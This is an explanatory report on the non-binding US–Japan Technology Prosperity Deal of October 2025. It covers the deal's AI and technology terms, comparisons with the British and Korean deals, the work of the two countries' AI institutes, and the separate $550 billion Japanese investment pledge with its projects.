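# The US–Japan Technology Prosperity Deal of October 2025

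## What was signed in Tokyo, by whom, and does it bind anyone?

The United States and Japan signed the US–Japan Technology Prosperity Deal in Tokyo on 28 October 2025. It is a non-binding memorandum on artificial intelligence (AI) and six other fields of technology. The Trump administration uses the same name for a series of such memoranda with friendly governments. Britain signed the first in September 2025, and Japan and South Korea followed during President Donald Trump's trip to Asia at the end of October. The Japanese deal is a single five-page document, the Cabinet Office of Japan's *Memorandum of Cooperation Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal*. A separate US–Japan memorandum, dated 4 September 2025, deals with $550 billion of Japanese investment in the United States. None of that money is part of the technology deal, although news about both memoranda came out on the same day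 in October.

### The signing

Trump was in Tokyo for a summit with Takaichi Sanae, who had become Japan's prime minister a week earlier, but neither leader signed the technology memorandum. Michael Kratsios signed for the United States as director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president on science and coordinates federal research policy. Onoda Kimi signed for Japan. She was minister of state for economic security, science and technology policy, and intellectual property strategy (McKenzie 2025, *US Signs Tech Deals with Japan and South Korea*), so she was responsible for both research policy and protecting sensitive technology.

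Onoda spoke mostly about security. According to Jiji Press' *Japan, U.S. to Enhance Cooperation on Rare Earths, AI* (2025), she told Kratsios that the two countries had to work closely together "as the battle for hegemony over important technologies intensifies". In a speech in Japan the same day, Kratsios presented the deal as part of the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, whose pillars include international diplomacy. "We reject global governance of AI innovation," he said, and offered bilateral agreements like the Japanese one as the alternative.

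Japan's science minister signed, rather than its trade or foreign minister, most likely because of how each government divides responsibilities. OSTP has no counterpart in Japan's trade or foreign ministries. Its nearest equivalent is the Cabinet Office, which coordinates science policy across government and represents Japan in the memorandum "for the purposes of Science and Technology Policy". A coordinating body also suits the contents, since the work would fall to agencies under several ministries. The memorandum has no tariff or market-access terms for a trade minister to negotiate, and it is not a treaty. The choice of signatories for the other documents that day followed a similar logic. Takaichi signed a framework on critical minerals, and the transport minister, Kaneko Yasushi, signed a shipbuilding memorandum with the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick.

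### The six fields besides AI

The memorandum covers seven fields, by Jiji Press's count, under two headings. One heading is AI, and the other, "Trusted Technology Leadership", covers research security, advanced mobile networks, pharmaceutical and biotechnology supply chains, quantum technology, fusion energy and space. The AI entry is the longest and ranges from joint research to exports and the two countries' AI safety institutes. The other six vary a good deal in specificity.

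Research security means guarding universities and laboratories against theft and covert interference. The two governments intend to identify threats to research, help universities, research organisations and companies prepare to deal with them, and work with allies to get others to adopt similarly strict practices. The entry does not mention China or any other country, although Jiji Press described the day's agreements as a joint effort to counter China's growing presence.

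The entry on mobile networks is the most detailed of the six. It concerns the radio access network, the masts and base stations that connect phones to the rest of the system. Japan's communications ministry and the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration are to work on a trusted supply chain that uses Open RAN and AI-RAN. Open RAN is a set of common interfaces that lets an operator combine equipment from different makers, and AI-RAN uses AI in running the network. Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology and the US National Science Foundation would support joint research on 6G, the next generation of mobile technology. The two governments also plan to collaborate on quantum networks, on all-photonics networks, which carry data as light from end to end, and on submarine cables in the Indo-Pacific, where Japan is a junction between North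 America and Asia.

On medicines and biotechnology, the two countries aim to find and fix weak points in the supply chains. The work would cover every phase of development and involve contract research organisations and contract manufacturers, which test and make drugs for other companies. The entry lists no drugs or ingredients and sets no target for reducing dependence on any supplier.

The quantum entry is similarly general. Quantum institutions and national laboratories in both countries would assess how well quantum machines perform, develop algorithms for them and work on the problems that arise when the technology is used outside the laboratory. The two governments also intend to train young scientists and engineers and to align their efforts to secure quantum technology and its supply chains.

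Fusion, the joining of light atomic nuclei to release energy, is the only nuclear technology in the memorandum. The stated goal is to support the development and deployment of commercial fusion reactors. The terms cover supply chains for magnets and high-power components, the fuel cycle, neutron modelling, materials, and the "blanket", the layer around the hot fuel that absorbs neutrons and captures their heat. The only facility named is JT-60SA, a large experimental fusion machine in Japan, which Japan built with the European Union.

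The two countries intend to continue their partnership in civil spaceflight, aeronautics and science. The space entry covers the International Space Station, future surface missions under Artemis (NASA's programme to return people to the Moon) and support for commercial space. It also covers clearing orbital debris and coordinating better to track objects in orbit. The White House wrote in *The United States Signs Technology Prosperity Deals with Japan and Korea* that the deal "recognizes and expands Japan's commitment to the Artemis program". That is stronger than the signed text, in which the governments only "intend to continue their strong partnership" and Japan promises no new contribution.

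The Japanese memorandum does not mention fission, the process that powers every nuclear plant now in operation. The reactors that people sometimes associate with the deal are on the project list under the separate investment memorandum. The British deal may have added to the confusion, because it has the same name and covers fission at length. The British text, which the White House published as *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America*, sets goals of completing reactor design reviews within two years and site licensing within one, and of full independence from Russian nuclear fuel by the end of 2028. The Japanese memorandum has no such dated targets in any field.

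### What the legal clauses do

The memorandum creates no legally binding rights or obligations under either country's domestic law or under international law, and it commits neither side to spend money. Cooperation has to fit within each country's existing laws, and the memorandum is not meant to affect any agreement already in force between the two countries.

The memorandum's vocabulary fits these clauses, because the drafters avoided words that diplomats usually reserve for treaties. The two governments are "Participants" rather than "Parties", they "intend to" collaborate rather than "shall", and the memorandum "becomes operative" rather than "enters into force". The Japanese translation, the Cabinet Office of Japan's *日本国政府とアメリカ合衆国政府との間の技術繁栄ディールについての協力に関する覚書*, is a little firmer in places. For example, a government that wants to leave "should" give written notice in the English text,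 while the Japanese wording amounts to "must". Onoda and Kratsios signed only the English text, so the difference probably doesn't matter.

The memorandum took effect on signature and has no expiry date. The two governments can change it by a joint written decision, and either can end it by giving the other written notice. They then agree on an end date, and if they cannot agree, the memorandum lapses 180 days after the notice is delivered. The 180 days offer very little protection in practice, because a government that stopped cooperating without notice would breach no legal obligation.

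Cole Donovan, who worked on international science at OSTP and the State Department before joining the Federation of American Scientists, told McKenzie much the same thing two days after the signing. Donovan thinks the deals are not international agreements in the formal, legal sense, because they do not bind the countries that signed them, although the White House calls them "bilateral agreements". He compared them with other non-binding papers from earlier administrations, such as the statements on quantum cooperation issued during Trump's first term and under Biden.

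Donovan said that with enough support the memorandum could lead to significant collaboration, but that new projects might have to go through the full process of proposal and review in each country, and "it could be years before we actually see any tangible outcomes". His warning seems fair, because the memorandum has no budget and any money has to come from agencies that already have it, under their own rules.

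### The older agreement that does bind

The two countries also have a binding science agreement, the 1988 Agreement on Cooperation in Research and Development in Science and Technology, which the memorandum's preamble mentions. That agreement provides the formal framework for joint research between the two governments, including joint committees and rules on intellectual property. The memorandum leaves existing agreements as they are, so it neither replaces nor prolongs the 1988 agreement.

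When Japan and the United States signed the new, non-binding document in October 2025, their older, binding agreement was due to expire in less than three months. The two governments had extended it in July 2024 by only 18 months, to January 2026. South Korea, by comparison, had obtained a ten-year extension of its own science agreement with the United States in 2023.

Donovan thought the memorandum signalled an intention to extend the older agreement, and the two governments did extend it in 2026. The extension was less certain at the time. Earlier in 2025 the State Department had abolished its Office of Science and Technology Cooperation, which had negotiated and overseen thousands of international science agreements. When McKenzie asked the department about the status of the agreement with Japan, the only reply was an automated email about delays during the government shutdown.

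### How the British and Korean deals compare

The 2025 deals with Japan, Britain and South Korea follow one template. The British text has nearly the same legal clauses as the Japanese: no binding obligations, no commitment of funds, and 180 days' notice if the governments cannot agree on an end date. Kanishka Narayan, a British technology minister, called the British deal "a political and policy-level understanding" in a parliamentary answer of January 2026, which appears in Parallel Parliament's *Trade Agreements* (2026). The Korean deal is even closer to Japan's. Heidlage and Ngiow, in *Trump Embraces Japan and Korea AI Tech Stacks and Investment Commitments*, found the two memoranda nearly identical in structure and scope, except that Japan's adds fusion, Open RAN and AI-RAN while Korea's adds advanced manufacturing. Korea, unlike Japan, also agreed to work with Washington to reduce burdens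 on technology companies and digital platforms, particularly barriers to data hosting. The deals differ more in follow-up. The Japanese memorandum provides for no committee, timetable or review, while the British text provides for a working group of ministers within six months of taking effect and a formal review every year. South Korea planned to work through its existing joint science committee with the United States, as Asia Business Daily reported in *Korea and U.S. Sign 'Technology Prosperity Deal (TPD)'*, and in February 2026 the two countries agreed to launch a dedicated working group, according to MLex's *South Korea, US form working group to implement AI, tech deal* (2026).

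A later deal with Sweden, set out in the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Between The Government of the United States of America* (2026), is also non-binding but provides for a joint committee. The Japan deal does not, so the lack of a committee is not common to the whole series.

The British deal is also the only one of the three from 2025 known to have broken down. Unlike the Japanese deal, it becomes operative only alongside "substantive progress" on the Economic Prosperity Deal, a broader trade arrangement that London and Washington had agreed in May 2025. In December 2025 Washington stopped work on the technology deal. Officials confirmed the pause to Reuters, and Smout (2025), in *US pauses implementation of $40 billion technology deal with Britain*, attributed it to American concerns over Britain's digital regulation and food standards. Free Malaysia Today reported in *UK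 looks to restart cooperation after US suspends tech deal* (2025) that Kratsios then wrote on X that Britain had to make "substantial progress" in the trade talks before the deal could resume. The $40 billion in the Reuters headline roughly matches the £31 billion that technology companies pledged to invest in Britain alongside the memorandum, and is not part of the memorandum itself.

Britain has since recovered part of the deal. The trade minister, Chris Bryant, told a parliamentary committee in May 2026 that collaboration on civil nuclear energy had reopened in January, but that the working group of ministers would meet only "when cooperation on the deal is resumed in full" (quoted in Beyond the Vote, *Letter from the Minister of State for Trade*, 2026). Later that month, another member of parliament asked what progress the government had made in setting up the group. The reply mentioned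 continuing talks between ministers but not the group (UK Parliament, *Trade Agreements*, 2026). *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026) reports that the revival was still partial by late October, with the two sides stuck on Britain's digital services tax and online safety rules.

Japan's memorandum has no such link to a trade deal, so the United States could not suspend it on that basis. This may not protect Japan much, because the memorandum contains no binding obligations and the United States could withhold cooperation during a trade dispute without a clause allowing it.

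## What does the memorandum say about AI?

The AI terms take up about a page of the memorandum and consist of an introductory paragraph and eight "focus areas" of about a sentence each. They are no more binding than the rest of the memorandum. Only two focus areas, on research and on the countries' AI safety institutes, name organisations, so it is unclear which ministry or agency would carry out the other six.

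### Research, computing, policy, guidelines and children

The research entry covers applying AI to science, industry and society, not building larger models. It names the US National Science Foundation, two Japanese funding agencies, the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST) and the Japan Society for the Promotion of Science (JSPS), and RIKEN, a large Japanese state research institute. The two governments had already announced $110 million in university AI partnerships in April 2024, pairing the University of Washington with Tsukuba and Carnegie Mellon with Keio, according to U.S. Embassy Tokyo's *The United States and Japan Announce Two New University-Corporate AI Partnerships* (2024). The memorandum adds no money to that. The $1 billion Genesis Mission partnership that followed in 2026 runs through the US Department of Energy, which the entry does not name.

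The governments intend to cooperate on the hardware that AI depends on, namely high-performance computers, leading-edge semiconductors and quantum computing. The memorandum names no project here either. An obvious candidate would have been Rapidus, the state-backed company trying to make leading-edge chips in Hokkaido with IBM's help.

Another entry covers "pro-innovation" policy, the Trump administration's usual term for light regulation. MeriTalk reported that Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, has urged other countries to adopt "performance-based" rules instead of centralised global regulation. Such rules set the results a system must achieve and let the developer choose the method. The policies also have a commercial purpose, which is to support the adoption of "a Japan and U.S.-led AI technology ecosystem".

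In a separate entry, the two governments say they want to understand each other's guidelines for developing and using AI, "with the goal of harmonizing practices as applicable". Japan's AI Safety Institute and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had already done some of this work in 2024, when they published "crosswalks" that match terms in Japan's voluntary AI Guidelines for Business with those in NIST's framework for managing AI risk. Further harmonisation may be harder now. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the US government told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its framework, while fairness remains a principle of the Japanese guidelines.

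Companies seem to care about this entry more than most, since following two sets of guidelines means more paperwork. BSA, the software industry's trade group, asked in *US-Japan* (2026) for "interoperable risk-based technology governance approaches", meaning compatible rules that are stricter for riskier uses. In October 2026, 130 American and Japanese companies also called for harmonised regulation and more cooperation on AI in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Joint Statement of the 63rd U.S.-Japan Business Conference* (2026).

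The last entry is about education and technology that help children "flourish in the digital era", and about getting young people ready for work. In the introductory paragraph, the two countries also promise to safeguard children's "digital wellbeing", but the entry contains nothing about protecting them.

### Exporting the full AI stack

Under the export entry, the two governments are to promote sales of the "full stack" of Japanese and American AI: infrastructure, hardware, models, software, applications and related standards. Much of this wording comes from American policy. The AI Action Plan recommended that the US Commerce Department collect proposals from groups of companies for complete AI export packages, and Trump ordered a programme to do this the day the plan came out. Two weeks later, Kratsios (2025) said in *Remarks by Director Kratsios at the APEC Digital and AI Ministerial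 Meeting* that a package would contain chips, servers, cloud services, data systems, models, security and finished applications for fields such as health care and farming. The US government could help buyers and sellers with loans, loan guarantees, equity investments and political risk insurance.

The Commerce Department launched the American AI Exports Program on 21 October 2025, a week before the signing in Tokyo. The department first asked the public which regions to prioritise and what federal support exporters need. According to Mintz's *White House Pursues Multilateral Approach to AI Leadership Amid Trade Negotiations*, "industry-led consortia" would then submit packages, which the Commerce Department would review with the State, Defense and Energy departments and OSTP.

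The aim is to get other countries to build on American technology before they build on Chinese technology. At the APEC meeting, Kratsios told the governments present that they would want "America's AI infrastructure already in place" when the next breakthroughs came. Japan can serve this plan as both a customer and a partner that supplies parts of a package and makes it look less purely American to buyers in Southeast Asia.

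Japan has no company whose models compete with the best American ones, so its exports would mostly come from other layers of the AI stack. It is a major supplier of chipmaking machines and the specialised materials used in chip factories, and it also makes industrial robots, sensors and network equipment. CSIS's *An “America First” Tech Stack Cannot Be America Alone* argues that the United States needs foreign partners where it lacks capacity, above all in advanced wireless equipment. Its examples are Ericsson, Nokia and Samsung, but Japan's NEC and Fujitsu also make such equipment. Robots may be the better opportunity. According to IANS's *US, Japan deepen technology partnership* (2026), the two governments' joint statement, issued in Kyoto in October 2026, proposes combining Japanese hardware, robot manufacturing and industrial data with American models.

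In February 2026 the United States also announced a National Champions Initiative, meant to include companies from partner countries in American AI packages. Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, said that no country should have to choose between buying the American AI stack and developing its own AI. The initiative could help Japanese suppliers, although they would still be joining an American stack.

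The White House summary of the deal is blunter than the signed text, stating that the deal "will advance American interests through coordinated U.S.-Japanese AI exports". In the memorandum, the governments want to promote AI "in a mutually beneficial manner", and nothing obliges them to coordinate their exports. The difference is not very significant, because the summary was written for an American audience and has almost the same sentence about South Korea. But the summary is probably a fair guide to what Washington wanted from the clause.

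### Export controls and other protection measures

The memorandum does not define "protection measures". The term most likely refers mainly to export controls, though it could also cover the screening of foreign investment. Export controls require a company to get a government licence before it sells certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. Officials can refuse the licence because of the product, the buyer or the buyer's planned use. The most important controls for AI apply to advanced chips and the machines that make them, and the American controls mainly target China.

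The two governments intend to ensure "rigorous enforcement" of existing measures, strengthen measures for "critical and sensitive technologies" and make the AI supply chain more resilient. In the introductory paragraph, they are a little more cautious about new controls and only acknowledge "the importance of strengthening such measures". The difference might be an accident of drafting, or it might reflect Japanese reluctance.

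Japan would have reasons to be reluctant to strengthen its export controls. It already controls exports under its Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act, and in July 2023 it began requiring licences for 23 more types of chipmaking equipment, about nine months after the United States restricted its own sales to China. Strengthening these rules could mean adding products to the list, checking more closely where goods end up, or stopping Japanese engineers from servicing machines that Chinese factories already own. Japanese toolmakers would bear much of the cost, because China is one of their largest markets, and China could retaliate by withholding minerals that Japan needs.

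According to Mintz, the Trump administration is trying under the AI Action Plan to align Japan, South Korea and Southeast Asian countries on AI standards and export controls "defined by the US". The memorandum does not go that far. It names no country or product, and neither signatory runs its country's export controls, which are the job of the trade ministry in Tokyo and the Commerce Department in Washington. American officials can cite the clause when they ask for tighter rules, but Japan would still have to decide on each one.

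On 12 December 2025, Japan joined the United States and five other countries in signing the *Pax Silica Declaration*, which began a US-led initiative on the supply chain for chips and AI, according to the Hudson Institute. The declaration is separate from the memorandum but likewise describes "trustworthy systems" as essential to the signatories' security and prosperity.

### What the two institutes do

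The entry on the AI safety institutes is the longest of the eight. The American institute is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small part of NIST. The Biden administration set it up as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Commerce Department renamed it in June 2025. CAISI tests advanced models, including Chinese ones, studies how to measure their capabilities and helps develop voluntary standards. It also works with other federal agencies on how to assess AI systems before buying them.

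The Japan AI Safety Institute (Japan AISI) opened in February 2024. It works under policies set by the Cabinet Office and other ministries, and so far it has done more advising and publishing than testing. Its *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) describes guides to evaluating AI and to red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. In September 2025 the institute released a free software tool so that companies could run such evaluations themselves. It still lists developing its own ability to evaluate AI as a future task.

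Before the memorandum, the two institutes worked together mostly through an international network that the American institute founded in November 2024. Its members are government bodies from Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. They have shared their methods and carried out joint tests, including one on how to evaluate models in different languages.

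In the memorandum, the two governments say they want to advance this partnership and "refocus" it towards promoting AI innovation. The institutes would work on metrology, the science of measurement, and on industry standards. Metrology matters because two laboratories can now get different results from the same model if they word the questions differently or allow a different number of attempts. A company that wants to sell a system in both countries would benefit from a test that both accept. The institutes would also try to improve understanding of advanced models and of AI in particular sectors.

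This changes little for Japan. The Japan AI Safety Institute already had staff on the Japanese committees that work on international AI standards, and its members chaired the drafting of two national standards. The refocusing fits the institute's existing work better than an ambitious programme of testing frontier models would have.

### A retreat from safety work, or a new label?

The memorandum's AI terms use the word "safety" only in the Japanese institute's name. They use "secure and trustworthy" twice, in the introduction and in the entry on the institutes. The wording is clearly deliberate, but people can reasonably disagree about whether the institutes' work changed too.

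There is good evidence for a retreat. The partnership's stated mission is now "to promote AI innovation", with security and trust as the means. Kratsios has been open about the priorities behind this, arguing in New Delhi in February 2026 that a focus on "safety and speculative risks" holds back competition, protects established companies and isolates developing countries. The White House summary narrows the partnership further, to "metrology and standards innovation", and omits both a secure and trustworthy ecosystem and understanding advanced models.

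But CAISI kept testing models for dangerous abilities. On 5 May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it examine their models before release, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). Developers may give it versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, which testers need to find out what a model could do if misused. The international network also dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025 but kept working much as before. Two months later it published a list of agreed practices for automated evaluations, as NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* shows.

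The change therefore seems to be just a new label for tests of dangerous abilities, but it is a real retreat for much of the rest. Japan AISI's definition of AI safety includes fairness, privacy and transparency as well as security. Japan can still work on all of these under the memorandum, but its American partner is unlikely to help much with fairness.

Changes at CAISI since the signing may matter more to Japan than the memorandum's wording. On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered the government to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) explains, and the institute is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. In October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that three of the institute's senior officials would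 move to the White House and report to Kratsios and the national cyber director. Commerce Secretary Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to co-manage the institute six months earlier. If so, Kratsios, who signed the memorandum for the United States, now helps run the institute that is supposed to carry out part of it.

In November an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), added that the institute had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. The second point can no longer be entirely true, because NIST lists a draft guide under the new name, on measuring how much AI improves what people can do, and is taking comments until February 2027. Japan has an interest in seeing the institute continue to publish, because shared measurement methods are of little use if one partner withholds its results.

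### Kratsios in Tokyo and the Hiroshima process

Kratsios spoke of America's "deep respect for Japan as a trusted technology partner", McKenzie reported, in the same speech in which he rejected global governance of AI in favour of bilateral deals. The praise was slightly awkward because Japan had spent the previous two years promoting international rules for AI.

The memorandum does not mention the Hiroshima AI Process or anything it produced. Japan launched the process in 2023, when it chaired the G7 group of rich democracies. That October the G7, including the United States under President Biden, agreed on guiding principles and a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. Under the code, developers should look for and reduce risks before and after release, and publish what their systems can and cannot do. Since 2025 companies have been able to report through the Organisation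 for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) on how they follow the code.

The two approaches conflict less than Kratsios's speech in New Delhi suggests. He objected to "bureaucracies and centralized control" and singled out the United Nations' dialogue on AI governance, but the Hiroshima code is voluntary and has no central authority. He also warned countries against international efforts that are "purely symbolic". A critic could apply that description to both the voluntary code and the non-binding memorandum.

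Japan has not chosen between the deal and global AI governance. The Cabinet Office was Japan's signatory to the deal, which Kratsios had presented as the alternative to global governance. Three months after the signing, in January 2026, the Cabinet Office and Japan AISI held an international forum on AI governance, the Hiroshima Global Forum for Trustworthy AI. The word "trustworthy" probably helps Japan do both, since the US and Japanese governments can both use it without agreeing on what it requires.

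### The fit with Japanese law

Japan's AI law is consistent with most of the memorandum. The AI Promotion Act, which parliament passed in May 2025, has no fines and bans no type of AI. The government can investigate harmful uses and advise companies, but otherwise relies on existing laws and voluntary guidelines. The law is probably about as light as American officials would want, and Japan could call its policy "pro-innovation" without changing anything.

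The memorandum matches Japanese policy less closely on international rules. Under the act, the state is to take an active part in making international norms, and leadership on AI governance is one of the main policies in Japan's first AI basic plan, which the cabinet adopted in December 2025. If the United States opposed norms that Japan was promoting, the memorandum would give Japanese officials no guidance on whether to keep promoting them or side with the United States.

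Exports could cause more trouble, because the basic plan also calls for Japan to strengthen its own ability to develop AI, including models that suit its language and culture. An American package that includes a model competes directly with this effort, and domestic developers lose a customer each time a Japanese ministry or company buys one. American open models, which Japanese companies can adapt and run themselves, would reduce the conflict. So would packages that include a Japanese model, if the National Champions Initiative produces any.

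## How is the deal tied to Japan's $550 billion investment pledge, and how did Japan receive it?

The technology deal is linked to Japan's $550 billion pledge politically but not legally. The memorandum does not mention tariffs or the pledge, and it commits no money. Joint research under it would not count towards the $550 billion, because the pledge covers only projects in the United States that the US president has selected.

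The technology deal and the investment pledge came out of the same diplomacy. On 28 October 2025 Trump and Takaichi signed *Implementation of the Agreement* (2025), a short statement promising to carry out July's trade agreement and September's investment memorandum. It does not mention the technology deal. The White House announced both in *President Donald J. Trump Drives Forward Billions in Investments from Japan*, with the investments at the top and the technology deal near the end, under a separate heading. In July 2026 a senior Japanese Foreign Ministry official also drew a connection, crediting the tariff deal with laying "the foundations of Japan-U.S. cooperation over critical minerals and AI", according to Jiji Press' *20 Pct of Japan's Pledged U.S. Investments Underway, 1 Year On* (2026). The official probably meant that other cooperation became easier once the tariff dispute was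 over.

### From the tariff talks to the investment memorandum

Under the trade agreement of 22 July 2025, the United States cut a planned 25% tariff on Japanese goods to 15%, and Japan promised to invest $550 billion in American industry. Akazawa Ryosei, then minister for economic revitalisation, had spent more than three months negotiating for Japan. He later said in METI's *Press Conference by Minister Akazawa (Excerpt)* (2025) that Japan had refused to lower its own tariffs and had proposed the investments instead. But Japan also promised to buy an extra $8 billion a year of American farm goods and other products, as well as 100 Boeing aircraft, according to the two governments' *Joint Statement on the Framework Agreement between the United States and Japan*.

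Chou of the Hudson Institute pointed out that the initial terms of the July agreement did not specify how Japan would finance the investments, who would run the fund or how the United States would get the 90% of profits that Trump had announced. Akazawa and Lutnick answered most of these questions in the two governments' *Memorandum of Understanding* on the investments, which they signed in Washington on 4 September.

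Under the terms of the investment pledge, an Investment Committee chaired by the US commerce secretary recommends projects, and the US president selects them. Before making a recommendation, the committee should consult a second body with members from both countries, where Japan can raise strategic and legal concerns. This body first met in December 2025 and discussed about $400 billion of candidate projects, according to Jiji Press' *Japan, U.S. Discuss Projects over Japanese Funding* (2025). The United States manages the company that holds each investment. Japanese suppliers get preference over other foreign suppliers "where feasible and available".

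Two Japanese state institutions bear most of the financial risk. The Japan Bank for International Cooperation (JBIC) lends money and buys stakes, while Nippon Export and Investment Insurance (NEXI) guarantees loans from private banks. Most of the $550 billion would therefore be credit that Japan expects to get back. *From Reciprocal Tariffs to Economic Security*, an analysis on Nippon.com, describes the sum as an "envelope" of finance and guarantees rather than a direct transfer. JBIC (2026) reported a budget of ¥7.15 trillion for the scheme in fiscal 2025 and a request for another ¥14.35 trillion in 2026. The two total about $134 billion at the October 2026 exchange rate, roughly a quarter of the pledge.

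After the president selects a project, Japan has at least 45 business days to provide the money in dollars. The two countries then split the cash the project generates equally until Japan has received the repayment and interest it is due. After that, the United States takes 90% and Japan 10%.

Suppose Japan puts $10 billion into a plant with a life of 20 years, at 5% interest. In the first year Japan is due $500 million of its capital and $500 million of interest. If the plant pays out $3 billion that year, each country gets $1 billion, and the remaining $1 billion is split, with $900 million going to the United States and $100 million to Japan. Japan ends up with $1.1 billion and the United States with $1.9 billion, before tax. If the plant pays out only $1.5 billion, each country gets $750 million, and Japan has to wait for the other $250 million it is due. A project therefore has to pay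 out at least twice what Japan is due for Japan to be repaid on schedule.

The selected investments should be made by 19 January 2029, the last full day of Trump's term. Japan can refuse to fund any of them after consulting the United States, but it would then lose the interest part of its returns until the United States had gained as much as Japan had withheld. The president could also put new tariffs on Japanese goods at any rate he chose. The Japan Times called this a "boomerang" clause. Lutnick said the day after the signing that tariffs would go "back up" if Japan did not keep to the terms, according to Bloomberg Law's *Japan Risks Tariffs Hike If It Shuns Trump Investment Picks* (2025). CSIS's *New Documents Reveal Next Steps for U.S.-Japan Trade Deal* argues that the executive order that put the tariff cut into effect also gives Washington "persistent leverage", because the president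 can amend it if Japan falls short.

Like the technology deal, the investment memorandum is not legally binding, and either country can end it with written notice. Unlike the technology deal, it includes a tariff clause, which applies only when Japan declines to fund a project, so Japan could leave the technology deal without triggering it.

### The 21 projects in the joint fact sheet

People probably confuse the two deals mainly because of the *Joint Fact Sheet for Japan-U.S. Investment*, a list of projects that the Japanese and US governments released on the day of the technology signing. It lists 21 projects, 16 of which have dollar figures, totaling $393.45 billion. Energy accounts for $327 billion of this, AI infrastructure for $60 billion, and critical minerals and related projects for $6.45 billion.

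Up to $200 billion of the energy total is for fission reactors. Westinghouse would build large AP1000 reactors and small modular reactors, which can be partly assembled in factories, for up to $100 billion. GE Vernova Hitachi would build small reactors of a different design, the BWRX-300, for up to another $100 billion. Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, Toshiba and IHI might take part in the Westinghouse project. Japan can contribute reactor parts as well as money. The United States can no longer forge the largest ones, while Japan Steel Works had about 80% of the world market for them in 2021, according to American Action Forum's *U.S.-Japan Trade Deal*.

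The AI infrastructure projects mostly involve electrical equipment. Mitsubishi Electric would supply generators, cooling and backup power for data centres (up to $30 billion). Murata would supply electronic components and Panasonic would supply energy storage (up to $15 billion each). Toshiba, Hitachi, Fujikura and TDK are listed without dollar amounts. None of the seven entries is for building AI models or the processors that run them.

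The fact sheet defines these sums as the "total scale of business (investment, revenue, etc.)", and nearly all are upper limits, so they are not investments that Japan has agreed to make. For a supplier like Panasonic, much of the $15 billion could be sales, which would bring money into Japan rather than take it out. The two governments only "welcome the interest" of companies in launching the projects. American Action Forum overstates Japan's commitment when it describes the Japanese government as committed to funding part of the Westinghouse reactors.

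Akazawa, by then trade minister, was careful to tell reporters that day that "simple aggregation" of the figures gave about $400 billion, and that the US president would still have to select any project for the $550 billion scheme. The White House was less careful, writing in its own list that Japan and Japanese companies had "outlined their commitments" to the investments. The figures in that list add up to about $513 billion. The extra $120 billion comes from figures for Toshiba, TDK and Fujikura that are not in the joint fact sheet, and apparently from $50 billion for ENTRA1, a developer of gas and nuclear power plants. Jiji Press' *Japan, U.S. Unveil Investment Projects Worth 400 B. Dollars* (2025) suggested that the announcement was meant to show progress on the tariff deal, which seems right.

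### Where the money has gone since

By October 2026 the two governments had announced three investment rounds, with seven projects worth up to about $130 billion:

| Round | Project | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Gas-fired power, including for AI data centres | $33.3 billion |
| | Crude oil export infrastructure | $2.1 billion |
| | Synthetic industrial diamonds | $0.6 billion |
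| March 2026 | Small modular reactors in Tennessee and Alabama | up to $40 billion |
| | Gas-fired power in Pennsylvania | up to $17 billion |
| | Gas-fired power in Texas | up to $16 billion |
| October 2026 | Two chip factories in New York State | $10 billion, possibly rising to $21 billion |

Some of these projects resemble entries in the October 2025 fact sheet, but their prices differ. The small reactors are again a GE Vernova Hitachi project, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strengthens U.S.-Japan Alliance*, but at up to $40 billion instead of $100 billion. None of the three rounds included the large Westinghouse reactors, although the two countries were still discussing nuclear plants in July 2026.

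Lending is far behind the announcements. In July, Jiji put progress at about 20% of the pledge, counting the full value of the first six projects. By September, JBIC and private banks had signed only five loan contracts, worth about $6.8 billion or 1.2% of the pledge, according to *対米投資で初の半導体案件、NY州に約100億ドル 年内着工、最大210億ドルへ拡大も* (春夏冬, 2026). The loans covered the three first-round projects and the two second-round gas projects, but not the reactors. Lenders release money in stages as construction advances, so the gap does not mean that Japan is holding back. The 1.2% is still the better guide to how much Japan has committed so far.

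The third round was the first to include a chip project. In Washington in September, Akazawa had said that AI and semiconductors would carry "very significant weight" in it (Stan, *Japan says progress made on $550B pact*, 2026). On 14 October the American chipmaker GlobalFoundries announced that it would run two new factories at its site in Malta, New York. Japan would finance them, and GlobalFoundries would provide the technology and staff. The first $10 billion pays for a factory that should open in 2029, and the second factory would need roughly another $10 billion (Associated Press, *GlobalFoundries to open 2 new chip plants in New York*, 2026). Construction of the first was due to start before the end of 2026. At full capacity, it should add about 900,000 wafers a year to American production.

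Three Japanese companies are interested in supplying the project, Tokyo Electron and SCREEN with chipmaking machines and Tokyo Ohka Kogyo with materials. Renesas, a Japanese chipmaker, plans to buy some of the output. In a separate agreement, the US Commerce Department is to take about 4% of GlobalFoundries, which brings the government's stake to 7%, according to Dina (2026), in *GlobalFoundries to run two Japan-funded fabs as US stake rises to 7%*. In its announcement, Japan did not say how much JBIC would lend, or when.

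### Do the projects serve the memorandum's AI aims?

The seven projects only partly serve the memorandum's goals. Power plants account for about $106 billion of the projects' $130 billion. Data centres need a lot of electricity, so these plants could help American AI companies, but the memorandum's AI terms do not mention electricity. The only energy technology in the memorandum is fusion, and none of the seven projects involves it.

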